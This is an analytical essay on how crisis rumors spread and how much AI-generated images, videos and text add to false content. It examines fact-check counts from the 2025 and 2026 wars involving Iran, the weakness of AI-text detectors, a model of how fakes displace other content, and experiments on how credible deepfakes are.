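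The podcast page *How rumors spread*, from Art of Citizenry, puts the danger more strongly and warns that AI "raises the stakes", but that is the host's summary of the conversation with Starbird. Starbird evidently thinks AI makes an old problem worse, though she gives no measurement of how much worse.

### Frames that arrive before the event

People with a stake in an event can supply a frame for interpreting evidence long before any evidence appears. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024), in *Misleading Ourselves*, call the result manipulated sensemaking. In June 2020, Trump wrote that foreign countries would print ballots and that the coming election would be rigged. That November, Arizona voters noticed that the Sharpie pens at polling stations bled through their ballots, and many concluded that someone was trying to void conservative votes. Election officials explained that the ballots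 were designed for Sharpies and that the marks would not affect the count, but this did little to calm people.

The researchers coded about 1,000 tweets on ten rumors from the 2020 and 2022 elections. They argue that people facing something new settle for a plausible explanation because they usually cannot check its accuracy at the time. People judge plausibility by how often their own side repeats a claim and by the standing of whoever makes it, so an accusation seems more plausible when a politician repeats it for months.

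Prochaska and colleagues also found that correcting a single frame may achieve little. In 2022 some people in Maricopa County switched from talking about fraudulent votes to talking about voters who had been denied a vote. They still blamed the Democrats, the government and the media. The researchers attribute this to a "deep story", a broad account of who is wronging whom that people use to produce particular frames as they need them. They describe their results as preliminary, and they cannot show how many voters would have suspected fraud without Trump's warnings.

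When a rumor's frame is strong, people can predict what will be taken as evidence for it. The Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that included Starbird, listed in advance the material it expected people to misread, and looks back on that list in *Rumors, Conspiracy Theories, and Unsubstantiated Claims About Voting* (2022). It had predicted, for example, that ordinary videos of workers moving ballots would reappear as proof of mysterious extra votes, as happened in Detroit. Anyone with an image generator can make the same prediction and fabricate the evidence without waiting for a real event.

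Manipulated sensemaking does not fit neatly into either the supply account or the demand account. Somebody supplied a falsehood, but it was a false expectation, supplied months before the event. French viewers received a much milder version when Rizet told them to expect more stories like the one about the couple. Nothing suggests that he meant to mislead anyone, but an image of a robbed couple would have confirmed that expectation.

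### Which parts of a rumor an image can change

The checklist that Spiro and Starbird adapted for election officials has ten factors. Their article does not discuss synthetic media, so the last column below extends their work.

| Factor | A rumor spreads further when | What a synthetic image can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the facts are unclear | Little at first, because the question usually comes before the image |
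| Diminished trust | people doubt officials and the press | Little at first, because the distrust is usually older than the event |
| Significance | the answer affects people's lives | Little, because smoke matters to families downwind with or without a picture |
| Familiarity | people have heard the story, or one like it, before | Something, because every copy repeats the claim |
| Novelty | the material is new | Much, because a generator can produce fresh scenes all night |
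| Emotion | it provokes anger, fear or outrage | Much, because the maker chooses the victim and the pose |
| Compelling evidence | there is a photo, a video or a first-person account | Much, because the image can stand in for a photograph nobody took |
| Participation | people can add evidence or interpretations | Much, because anyone can make another version |
| Network position | large accounts share it, or it moves between communities | Something, because a picture needs little translation |
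| Manipulation | organized groups game the platform | Little by itself, because somebody still has to push the image |

Ambiguity and importance, the two factors in the law of rumor, are among the factors that an image barely changes. This suggests that synthetic media mostly strengthens rumors in conditions that already favor them. A fake picture of a warehouse fire will probably not spread far in a town that has no interest in the warehouse. But a fake picture of smoke drifting upwind could persuade families upwind that the fire threatens them too, which would raise its importance. The framework also doesn't weight the factors, so four entries of "much" don't imply a large effect.

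How people take part in a rumor deserves more attention than it usually gets. During the windshield scare of 1954, people could take part by finding pits in their own windshields. A rumor about a distant riot gives most people nothing to inspect, but with an image generator they can contribute a scene of their own, whether or not they mean it as evidence.

*Rumoring Threat Framework for Election Officials*, a companion guide by Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), includes the question of whether the evidence for a rumor is hard to refute. A synthetic image can weaken a rumor on this point. Fact-checkers exposed the picture of the couple within two days, whereas Rizet's spoken story remained very hard to disprove.

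### Four jobs a synthetic image can do

An image can start a rumor. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a survey of the risks of image generators, cites Chinese state media on a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The authorities detained the person who published it, even though the post carried an AI label. No bridge had collapsed, so people had no reason to ask about one, and the video probably came before the rumor. The survey also lists AI-generated pictures of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport, which Reuters debunked in 2024. It is less clear whether those pictures came first, because Israel was bombing the city's suburbs that autumn and people may already have been asking about the airport.

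An image can also just illustrate a rumor that people are already telling. About four hours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, NBC News reported that an eight-year-old spectator had died. At 7:15 pm a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running the marathon. At 7:21 another user added a photograph of a girl running in a different race. Starbird and Maddock's team found more than 90,000 tweets spreading the story, about 44 for every correction. The photograph appeared only six minutes after the 7:15 tweet, so a modern image generator could hardly have produced a picture much sooner.

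An image can also keep a rumor alive. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) examines a false story that a woman had died at the Boston Marathon just before her boyfriend planned to propose. Less than an hour after the story appeared in the data, users began attaching a real Boston Globe photograph of a man comforting an injured woman. The first and highest peak in tweets was mostly text, while the second major peak consisted largely of tweets that linked to the photograph.

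Maddock and colleagues conclude that photographs set off additional bursts. That is plausible, but new wordings of the story also produced small spikes, and no one can observe how the story would have spread that evening without the photograph. In both Boston stories, the picture was an ordinary photograph with a false caption. Those cases show that a rumor can gain from a picture, but not that it gains more from a synthetic one.

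Finally, an image can express a feeling without anyone taking it literally. In 2024 a Facebook user in Ohio wrongly suspected that immigrants had eaten a neighbor's missing cat. Influencers spread the story, and activists then used AI to make pictures of Trump rescuing pets. As Starbird told her audience, the pictures were supposed to be funny. Viewers did not have to believe that Trump had carried a cat to safety for the pictures to help keep the rumor alive. Republican leaders shared them along with the allegation, and Trump repeated the allegation in a televised debate on 10 September.

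### Reading timestamps and replies

To judge whether an image started a rumor or illustrated an existing one, investigators can compare the earliest appearance of the claim in any form, including speech and private messages, with the earliest copy of the image. If the image is older, it may have started the rumor. If the claim is older and the image matches its details, the image probably illustrates it.

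Counting posts with and without an image over time can help show whether the image is keeping a rumor alive. Suppose posts about the warehouse smoke fall from 600 an hour to 100, and then a fake picture of dead birds appears. If the total climbs to 400 an hour and 320 of those posts carry the picture, it has probably revived the rumor. If text-only posts rise just as fast, something else may be the cause, such as a new bulletin. The picture could also have prompted some of the text-only posts, so the comparison can suggest that it had an effect but can't measure how large the effect was.

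Timestamps can easily mislead. The Boston researchers began collecting tweets more than two and a half hours after the explosions. The first tweet they have about the proposal is a retweet, so an earlier one must exist. Their 2014 paper also gives 2:43 pm and 2:50 pm as the times of the two tweets that falsely cited the police, although the surge they fueled came before 3 am. Anyone who relied on the printed times would conclude that the tweets came twelve hours after the surge. Converting every time to one time zone and checking it against an event whose hour is certain can catch such errors.

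Replies help show whether people take an image literally. Maddock and colleagues sorted tweets by whether they asserted a rumor, speculated about it, passed it on with a hedge, questioned it or corrected it. The same categories work for replies to an image. People who treat the image as evidence ask where the event happened, name a culprit or point out that a hand looks wrong, while people who treat it as a joke laugh, applaud or post another version.

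The sorting takes judgment, and two trained coders initially agreed on only 70% to 90% of the Boston tweets, depending on the rumor. People who reply are also a small, talkative part of the audience. Someone can laugh at a picture of Trump with a cat and still believe that immigrants eat pets, so what a reply suggests about the image is worth coding separately from what it suggests about the allegation.

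By these tests, the image of the couple at République probably illustrated Rizet's story. People disagreed over who the masked figures were, so at least some of them took it for a photograph. To tell whether the image also kept the story circulating, we would need hourly counts of posts with and without it, which the published fact-checks do not provide.

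## Counting how much false crisis content is AI-generated

Hourly counts of posts with and without a fake picture are rare, so most estimates of how common synthetic media is start from fact-checks. Researchers calculate what percentage of the false items that fact-checkers examined during a crisis involved AI. It was about a fifth for both the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. But fact-checkers chose which items to examine, so AI's share of everything false that people posted or saw could be very different.

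### About a fifth in both wars

The most detailed count is *Ballistic Fakes* (Yasur, Ram and Ring, 2025), a study for the Israel Internet Association, a nonprofit. It covers the twelve days of fighting in June 2025 and draws on 592 fact-checks. The researchers found 534 by searching Google's Fact Check Explorer, an international database, for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages, and took the other 58 from the X accounts of two Israeli groups. A coder from outside the team then recorded what was wrong with each item.

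These are the main results for the 534 international checks:

| What the fact-checkers found | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| The event happened at another time | 76% |
| True material had a false meaning attached | 71% |
| The event happened in another place | 63% |
| AI generated the content | 20% |
| Somebody invented the claim outright | 15% |
| Somebody impersonated an official source | 2% |

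The rows add up to far more than 100% because one item can have several faults. For example, an old video of an Israeli strike on Lebanon, presented as an Iranian strike on Israel, has the wrong time, the wrong place and a false meaning. AI items can also fall into several rows, so the remaining 80% is not simply recycled footage.

Announcing the study to other researchers, Ring called AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating false content, ahead of older techniques such as editing. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 70% of the false content was real material taken out of context. Both are correct, because someone can put a new caption on an old video without manipulating the video itself.

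AI was more common in still images (41%) than in videos (17%), but 84% of the checks concerned videos, so videos made up about seven in ten of the AI items.

The AI share also differed between the two sides. According to The Jerusalem Post, 72% of all the false content mainly served Iran and 24% could have served Israel, but 90% of the AI content served Iran. These figures imply that about a quarter of the pro-Iranian items and at most 8% of the pro-Israeli ones were AI-generated. Israel had asked people not to share pictures of places hit by missiles, so fakes may have filled the gap left by missing real images, as the interaction account predicts. But Iran restricted internet access during the war, which should have made real footage of damage there scarce too. Iran's supporters may instead have had more reason to exaggerate.

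Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, wrote on 1 April that the news agency AFP had published more than 500 fact-checks since the 2026 war began, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI. That is at least 100 fact-checks involving AI. AFP does not explain how it counted them. It publishes in many languages, so a video it debunked in three languages might count once or three times.

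### How fact-checkers choose and label items

Yasur and colleagues say they do not cover all the war's false content, but they assume that checks by dozens of professional organizations give a representative picture of it. This is doubtful, because fact-checkers do not choose items at random. The study found that most organizations concentrated on viral content. Fact-checkers also need something they can check. They can trace an old video to its original or search an AI image for a watermark, but they can't do either with a spoken rumor like Rizet's.

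Suppose 1,000 false items circulate about the warehouse fire, and AI made 100 of them. Fact-checkers examine 20 of the AI items and 80 of the other 900. AI items then make up 20% of the fact-checks but only 10% of the false items. If fact-checkers had found the AI items harder to recognize and examined only five of them, along with 95 others, AI items would have made up 5% of the fact-checks.

A few organizations can also account for much of a sample. The Jordanian group Misbar supplied 134 of the 534 international checks in the Israeli study, or 25%. The rate among all the other groups would have been about 13% if Misbar had found AI in 40% of its items, and about 23% if it had found AI in 10%. The database also leaves out any organization that does not tag its articles in the format Google's tool reads.

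Another difficulty is how sure a fact-checker must be before an item counts as AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 articles that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. In 33, the fact-checkers stated without reservation that AI was involved, and in another 13 they wrote "almost certainly" or something close to it. The other 66 used weaker words, such as "likely" or "possible", or did not assess the likelihood.

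A strict count would therefore include 29% of these articles, and a slightly looser one would include 41%. Nobody knows whether other organizations are equally cautious. If they are, a strict count would reduce a reported AI share of 20% to about 6%.

The British figures can't provide an AI share of their own, because the researchers found the articles mainly by searching Full Fact's website for terms such as "AI" and "artificial". Most of the articles also concerned politics rather than sudden crises. They do show that the number of AI fakes is a poor measure of danger. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 claims had little or no potential to cause specific harm. (These are not the same 66 as the articles with weaker wording.)

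### Counts with no usable total

Some of the most widely reported counts of AI-generated fakes come without a total for all false content. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). That is a lot of fakes, but they could be half of the false images and videos in circulation or one in a hundred.

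The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, counted crises instead of images. Its report *Adding Fuel to the Fire* identifies at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related threats appeared. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) names two of them: the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024 and the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach, Australia, in December 2025.

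This list shows that the problem recurs, but it doesn't show how common it is, because that would require knowing how many comparable crises had no AI content. A crisis with one fake image also counts as much as a crisis with thousands. The threats include networks of automated accounts and attempts to corrupt AI training data, as well as synthetic media.

Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* describes AI threats as playing "a significant role" in all 15 crises on the list, whereas Think Digital Partners writes only that they played a role.

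Users of X can write notes that add context to other people's posts, and X publishes the data on all of them. Wirtschafter, writing for the American research institute Brookings in 2026, could therefore measure AI-related notes as a share of the total. Wirtschafter searched the notes for terms related to AI and found more than 5,000 since the start of the 2026 war. Such notes had made up 7% to 8% of all notes for about two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

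These are percentages of notes that mention AI, and Wirtschafter warns that a mention does not prove anyone used AI. The writer may have mistaken real footage for AI, or may be defending it against that accusation. The search terms also include "bot", which would pick up complaints about automated accounts, and "palm", after a Google language model. During the war, many people thought a genuine video showed the Israeli prime minister with six fingers on one hand. A note explaining that the apparent extra finger was part of his palm could have counted as a mention of AI.

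The count can also miss AI-generated videos, because it leaves out notes that call a video fake without mentioning AI. Several people can write notes on the same post, so 5,000 notes may cover fewer than 5,000 posts.

### Why a fifth of the items may not be a fifth of the views

Even a perfect count of false items would leave out how many people saw each one. Suppose fact-checkers examine 100 false items about the warehouse fire, and 20 of them are AI-generated. Each of the other 80 has 5,000 views, for a total of 400,000. The share of views that went to AI content depends on how the 20 AI items performed:

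| How the AI items performed | Views of AI items | AI share of all views |
|---|---|---|
| 500 views each | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 5,000 views each | 100,000 | 20% |
| 19 with 500 views each and one with 600,000 | 609,500 | 60% |

AI makes up 20% of the items in every row. A single successful video raises its share of the views from 2.4% to 60%.

The calculation for any sample needs only two numbers. If s is AI's share of the items, and k is the average number of views of an AI item divided by the average for the other items, then:

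AI share of views = sk / (sk + 1 − s)

If 20% of false items are AI-generated, they need four times the average views of the others to account for half of all views. None of the fact-check counts from the two wars includes this ratio of average views.

The published view counts are large but have the same problem as the count of 110 fakes. Chopra describes an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing, which had more than 12 million views on X by the time a note appeared on it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* reports that fabricated war content apparently drew hundreds of millions of views in total. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group that Chopra cites, found more than a billion views for a network of X accounts that posted AI content about the war, though some of those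 views may have been of the accounts' other posts. None of these sources gives view counts for recycled footage.

Limited evidence suggests that AI items spread further than average. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys fact-checkers across Europe every month. Its *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reports that only 10% of the fact-checks from June 2025 involved AI, but AI content made up two of the four false stories that circulated most widely. One was a group of AI videos about the war, and the other was an image of the activist Greta Thunberg drinking a cocktail on a boat. However, this ranking relies on what fact-checkers reported rather than on measured views, and four stories are too few to estimate k.

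### AI-written text mostly goes uncounted

All these counts consist mainly of pictures and videos. Only 3% of the international checks in the Israeli study concerned text. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 18 texts, one of them written by AI. This is very little evidence of how many false posts AI wrote during the war. A fact-checker can show that a written claim is false without learning whether a person or a machine wrote it.

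Software cannot yet reliably fill this gap. For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) used AI to make three new versions of each of 3,000 real social media posts about nine disasters: a proofread copy, a new post written from the same facts, and a more emotional version of that new post. They counted the proofread copies as human, which gave them 6,000 human texts and 6,000 AI texts.

The researchers then tested 14 detector set-ups without training them on disaster posts. They measured the probability that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human text. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The 14 set-ups scored between 0.402 and 0.517. With the threshold set to flag few human texts as AI, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI texts.

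Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 posts about the warehouse fire. A detector that catches 3.6% of the AI posts flags 36. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 human posts, that adds 90. The detector then flags 126 posts, 90 of them written by humans, and the count gives an AI share of 1.26% when the true share is 10%.

An analyst who knew both error rates could correct the result:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI posts caught − false alarm rate)

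Here that gives (1.26 − 1) / (3.6 − 1), or 10%. If the analyst assumes a false alarm rate of 1.2% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to 2.5%. With a detector this weak, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can affect the estimate more than the true share of AI-generated content does.

Training one detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but Zhou and Zhan suspected that it was mostly picking up superficial features such as hashtags, links and length. A simple classifier using only seven such features scored 0.784 at telling the original human posts from the factual AI ones. When Zhou and Zhan evened out these differences, the trained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594.

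One small model wrote all the AI posts, so the exact scores may not apply to other models. Even a better detector would not measure the amount of false AI text, because a disaster victim may use AI to translate a true request for help, as Zhou and Zhan point out.

### Did the AI share rise between the two wars?

AI's share of false content was lower in some earlier events. Sam Stockwell, an Alan Turing Institute researcher quoted in Poland Insight, put it at around 4% to 5% in the 2024 European elections. Wirtschafter describes it as a small fraction in the early days of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023. Image and video generators kept improving between June 2025 and February 2026, so the share may have risen further between the two wars with Iran.

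The Israeli study's 20% for 2025 and AFP's 20% to 25% for 2026 suggest at most a small rise, but the first figure comes from 47 organizations and the second from one. The Israeli sample includes too few AFP checks to compare AFP with itself. There are only 64, and even if they were a random sample and 20% of them involved AI, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, which is too large to detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

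EDMO's monthly surveys allow a better comparison because largely the same organizations answer a similar questionnaire each time (31 organizations in June 2025 and 34 in each of the 2026 months). The 2026 figures come from EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* and *Orbán's Fall Sends Shockwaves in Disinformation's European Ecosystem* (both 2026).

| Month | All fact-checks | About the war with Iran | Involving AI, on any topic |
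|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 212 (14%) | 147 (10%) |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 665 (39%) | 338 (20%) |
| April 2026 | 1,644 | 174 (11%) | 236 (14%) |

The share of fact-checks involving AI doubled between June 2025 and March 2026. Much more of the fact-checkers' work was about the war in March, which could explain part of the increase if AI was more common in war content than in other content. This shift would explain the whole increase only if AI was involved in about 45% of war checks and 4% of other checks in both months.

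The April figures make that explanation unlikely. At those rates, the fact-checkers would have found about 137 AI items that month, but they found 236. April also had fewer fact-checks about war than June 2025 but many more AI items. The AI share had already reached 20% in January 2026, before the war began. AI content therefore seems to have become more common across topics, at least among the items that European fact-checkers examined.

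EDMO does not publish a separate AI share for the war, so it is still unclear whether AI became more common in war content specifically. If every fact-check involving AI in June 2025 had concerned the war, AI would have been involved in 69% of the fact-checks about the war. The same calculation gives 51% for March 2026. Both figures are upper limits, so the actual share could have risen or fallen.

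Changes in detection could also distort the trend. Newer generators rarely produce extra fingers or other obvious faults, so fact-checkers may have missed more fakes in 2026. But more companies now add invisible watermarks to their images, which makes some fakes easier to identify. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The rise in notes on X that mention AI may also reflect people becoming quicker to suspect it.

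EDMO offers two possible reasons for the fall in April. There were fewer big events than in the previous months, and OpenAI had closed Sora, its video-generating app. The first reason fits the demand account and the second fits the supply account. Because both changes happened at about the same time, the monthly totals cannot separate their effects.

AFP or Misbar could largely settle the question about the two wars by reviewing its fact-checks from both, using the same definition of AI content and counting each fake once. Recording the views of every item, including recycled footage, would also provide the missing value of k.

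## Estimating what AI-generated content adds

Even a perfect count of views would not show how much synthetic media adds to the falsehoods people see. Suppose warehouses burn down in two cities, and people in each city see false pictures of the fire 100,000 times, including 20,000 views of AI-generated pictures. In the first city, the people who saw the AI pictures would otherwise have seen old photographs of other fires. In the second, they would have seen no false picture at all. AI pictures account for 20% of the false views in both cities, but they added none in the first and 20,000 in the second.

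### Why more supply may change little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. Their argument about quantity has four steps:

1. Falsehood is already cheap and plentiful. Anyone can invent a story, and false stories are rarely behind a paywall, unlike much good journalism.
2. Most people still see very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it, and these people differ from everyone else mainly in looking for it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans.
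3. Attention is finite. A false post has no effect until somebody sees it, and people can only look at so many posts.
4. Extra supply therefore matters only if falsehood is scarce or if people want falsehoods they cannot find. Given how freely people have always made up stories, the three researchers think neither is likely.

They argue that demand matters more than supply, noting that conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. Those countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

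They make a similar argument about quality. People see much more reliable news than misinformation, so a small improvement in reliable news can outweigh a large improvement in misinformation. By the estimate they use, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained overall.

Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and conclude that the large effects many had predicted did not happen. They argue that a flood of AI falsehoods would do harm only if AI helped liars more than honest writers and the falsehoods both reached people and persuaded them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument. They call reaching people the main bottleneck, because voters already get more messages than they can absorb. On persuasion, they cite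 a study that showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

They also doubt that realism matters much. *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version, notes that people have had Photoshop for decades but still mostly use crude fakes, which are "good enough" if they support the right story. It adds that a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

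### What changes when news is missing

This evidence mostly concerns what people see on average in rich democracies. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this and say they cannot rule out a larger harm elsewhere. But an information vacuum can also form in a rich democracy, and it weakens several steps of their argument.

People in an information vacuum want news, not misinformation, but they may accept a falsehood because they cannot tell the difference. Even if the three researchers are right that nobody is short of falsehoods, additional ones could still find an audience.

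The estimate of 20 to 100 also assumes that reliable content is plentiful. If a town's residents have seen one genuine photograph of a fire and seven false ones, improving the false ones matters more than improving the genuine one.

The advertising study is also a poor guide because votes rest on long-held loyalties, while few people have a settled opinion on whether a bridge collapsed that morning. People may therefore be easier to persuade about an event than about a candidate. However, Simon and Altay observe that people quickly accepted that Queen Elizabeth II had died, and attribute this to agreement among trusted sources. In an information vacuum, those sources have not yet reported what happened, so people lack the agreement that made the news of her death so convincing.

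Simon and Altay also expect trusted outlets to protect the public. Outlets can do this only when they have accurate information to report, and in France a national news channel broadcast the story of the robbed couple before anyone had confirmed it.

They concede that AI content could have a stronger effect in a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that people who look it up find poor material instead. But they see no reason why AI content would do better there than authentic material or older kinds of fakes. The disagreement is therefore about what people would have looked at if there had been no AI-generated content.

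### A model of displacement

Some simple arithmetic shows what each side has to assume. In the first hours after an event, people want a certain number of views of it, D. Real footage supplies R of them. Recycled footage would supply C of them if there were no synthetic media. The unmet demand, or gap, is then:

G = D − R − C

A synthetic picture can fill part of this gap or displace something else. If it displaces recycled footage, one false view replaces another and the total stays the same. The total rises only when the picture fills the gap or displaces real footage:

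extra false views = gap filled + real views displaced

The table applies this to three invented cases in which synthetic media fills the whole gap and displaces half of the recycled footage but none of the real footage.

| | Ordinary day | Well-filmed disaster | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views wanted (D) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real footage (R) | 9,900 | 900,000 | 50,000 |
| Recycled footage without AI (C) | 100 | 80,000 | 350,000 |
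| Gap (G) | 0 | 20,000 | 600,000 |
| Recycled views displaced | 50 | 40,000 | 175,000 |
| All synthetic views | 50 | 60,000 | 775,000 |
| Extra false views | 0 | 20,000 | 600,000 |

Demand for views is the same in both disasters, but synthetic media adds 30 times as many false views in the blackout as in the well-filmed disaster. The number of synthetic views also overstates what AI added, by a factor of three for the well-filmed disaster and by about 29% for the blackout.

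These numbers favor the interaction account only because of the assumptions behind them. A defender of the demand account would question the figure of 350,000 views for recycled footage in the blackout. If people were desperate for pictures, old videos might have spread much further and drawn 900,000 views. The gap, and therefore the number of extra false views, would then be 50,000.

A defender of the supply account would question the assumption that fakes displace no real footage. If fakes displaced a tenth of the real views in the well-filmed disaster, they would add 90,000 false views to the original 20,000. A fake can also create demand, as the invented bridge collapse in Chongqing probably did. The resulting views were not part of D, so they are a third source of extra false views.

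False views matter mainly if they lead to false beliefs. Suppose 10 out of every 100 views of recycled footage leave someone with a false belief. The effect of synthetic media then also depends on how convincing it is:

| False beliefs per 100 synthetic views | Change in the well-filmed disaster | Change in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1,000 | +21,250 |
| 10 | +2,000 | +60,000 |
| 15 | +5,000 | +98,750 |

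The result is negative because an unconvincing fake can reduce the number of false beliefs if it takes attention away from a more convincing old video. In the blackout, even unconvincing fakes do harm because most of them don't take attention away from other content.

The most important unknowns are therefore how far recycled footage could have spread in place of the fakes and whether fakes convince more people than recycled footage does.

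### Replies from the supply side

People who think AI has changed the situation can give several reasons why older fakes are a poor substitute.

One reason AI-generated content may add something is that old footage cannot match a specific new event. This applies only if the claim is unusual and people want to see that exact scene. The robbery in Paris fits well, since an existing photograph is unlikely to show two undressed octogenarians surrounded by masked men. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* describes AI videos that also fit, in which crying Ukrainian soldiers announce that they plan to desert. Some of these videos had millions of views.

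The reply is much weaker for explosions and fires, which look alike in most places. Hameleers, in *The visual nature of information warfare*, examined false images of armed conflicts from international fact-checking databases and found that they were mainly existing footage presented with a false time, place or context. A generator adds little when an old missile video would serve the same purpose. This could change as more people use generators. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, note that false pictures used to be rather repetitive and that recent evidence suggests they are becoming more varied.

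Another reply is that AI-generated fakes can arrive within minutes, but this speed matters only if they arrive before the alternatives. They have little advantage over recycled footage, which also appeared within minutes after the Boston bombing, but they can arrive before real footage and official statements. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread through verified accounts and briefly moved financial markets. There had been no explosion, so people had no reason to seek information about one until the image appeared. Traders who reacted within minutes could lose money even if officials denied the story soon afterwards.

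Another reply is that AI can increase the number of fakes, because one person can now make what used to take a large staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian operation around the 2016 US election, in which a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is about two and a half items per person a week, though the staff also had to run hundreds of pages, accounts and groups. *Generative propaganda* studies a propaganda site with ties to Russia that produced more disinformation, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using AI. A survey experiment found that the site's articles remained as persuasive as before.

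That is good evidence about production, but it does not show that more people read the site. Extra items matter only if they attract extra views, which they might do by luck. If each picture independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going viral, someone who posts 10 has about a 1% chance of at least one viral picture, and someone who posts 1,000 has about a 63% chance. But a viral fake adds to the views of false content only if another falsehood would not have gone viral instead.

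The volume of AI-generated content could also matter because people see the same images repeatedly. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found that people shown genuine and AI-generated images rated the ones they had seen before as more credible. Simon and Altay reply that, at least for statements, the effect of repetition disappears when people distrust the source. During a crisis, people often see copies of an image posted by strangers they have no particular reason to trust or distrust, so it is unclear how far that reply applies.

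*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) has the best data on how far AI falsehoods spread. It covers 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a user-written note that other users had rated helpful. The note writers identified AI content in 6,024 of the posts (7.3%). These posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were significantly more likely to go viral. This suggests that AI content's share of views may exceed its share of posts.

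However, posts that nobody noticed rarely get a helpful note, so the sample leaves out most AI posts that failed to spread. The AI posts in the sample were also more often entertaining, and the language model that the researchers used to classify posts rated them less believable and less harmful than the others. People may have shared many of them for fun. The data also end before the release of the video generators used during the 2026 war.

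### Do AI pictures convince people?

The remaining counterargument is that realistic AI pictures make people more likely to believe a claim. To test this, researchers need to compare how much people believe the same claim when it appears with an AI picture, with recycled footage and with no picture. Few experiments include all three.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) comes closest to estimating what AI-generated content adds. In its experiment, 982 Americans saw false news articles as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context. One article claimed that a missile had hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. Participants found all three versions of it equally credible. The other article announced an invented peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. Participants found the version with the out-of-context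 video more credible than the text alone, and somewhat more credible than the version with the AI image.

If this held generally, recycled video would be a good substitute for AI images, as the demand account assumes. But Hameleers and van der Meer collected their answers in December 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since then. They also compared a still image with a video, so the difference may come from movement rather than AI.

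The MH370 result does not fit the interaction account well. Nobody knows what happened to the aircraft, so pictures should have helped most with this kind of question, yet they made no difference. This may be because the mystery was almost ten years old and few people were urgently waiting for an answer.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared only videos, which is a fairer test. They showed 802 Austrians one of four clips of Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. Three were supposed to show that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine: a real video with a false caption, a crude edit, and a deepfake in which AI had changed her words and lip movements. The researchers measured how credible people found the clip and how strongly they then believed that she favored Christian refugees, on scales from 1 to 7.

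| Version | Credibility of the clip | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic video | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Crude edit | 3.28 | 4.25 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 |

People found the deepfake by far the least credible version, but those who saw it still believed the false claim more than those who saw the authentic video. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that hearing her say the words left a memory that outlasted people's doubts about the clip. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports that fake videos influence even viewers who have been warned about them. Asking people whether a picture looks real may therefore underestimate its effect.

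Compared with the real video with a false caption, though, the deepfake raised belief by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. The crude edit, which needed no AI, raised belief slightly more than either. The study also used 2023 technology and concerned a politician's views, which are quite different from an event that people are anxious to see.

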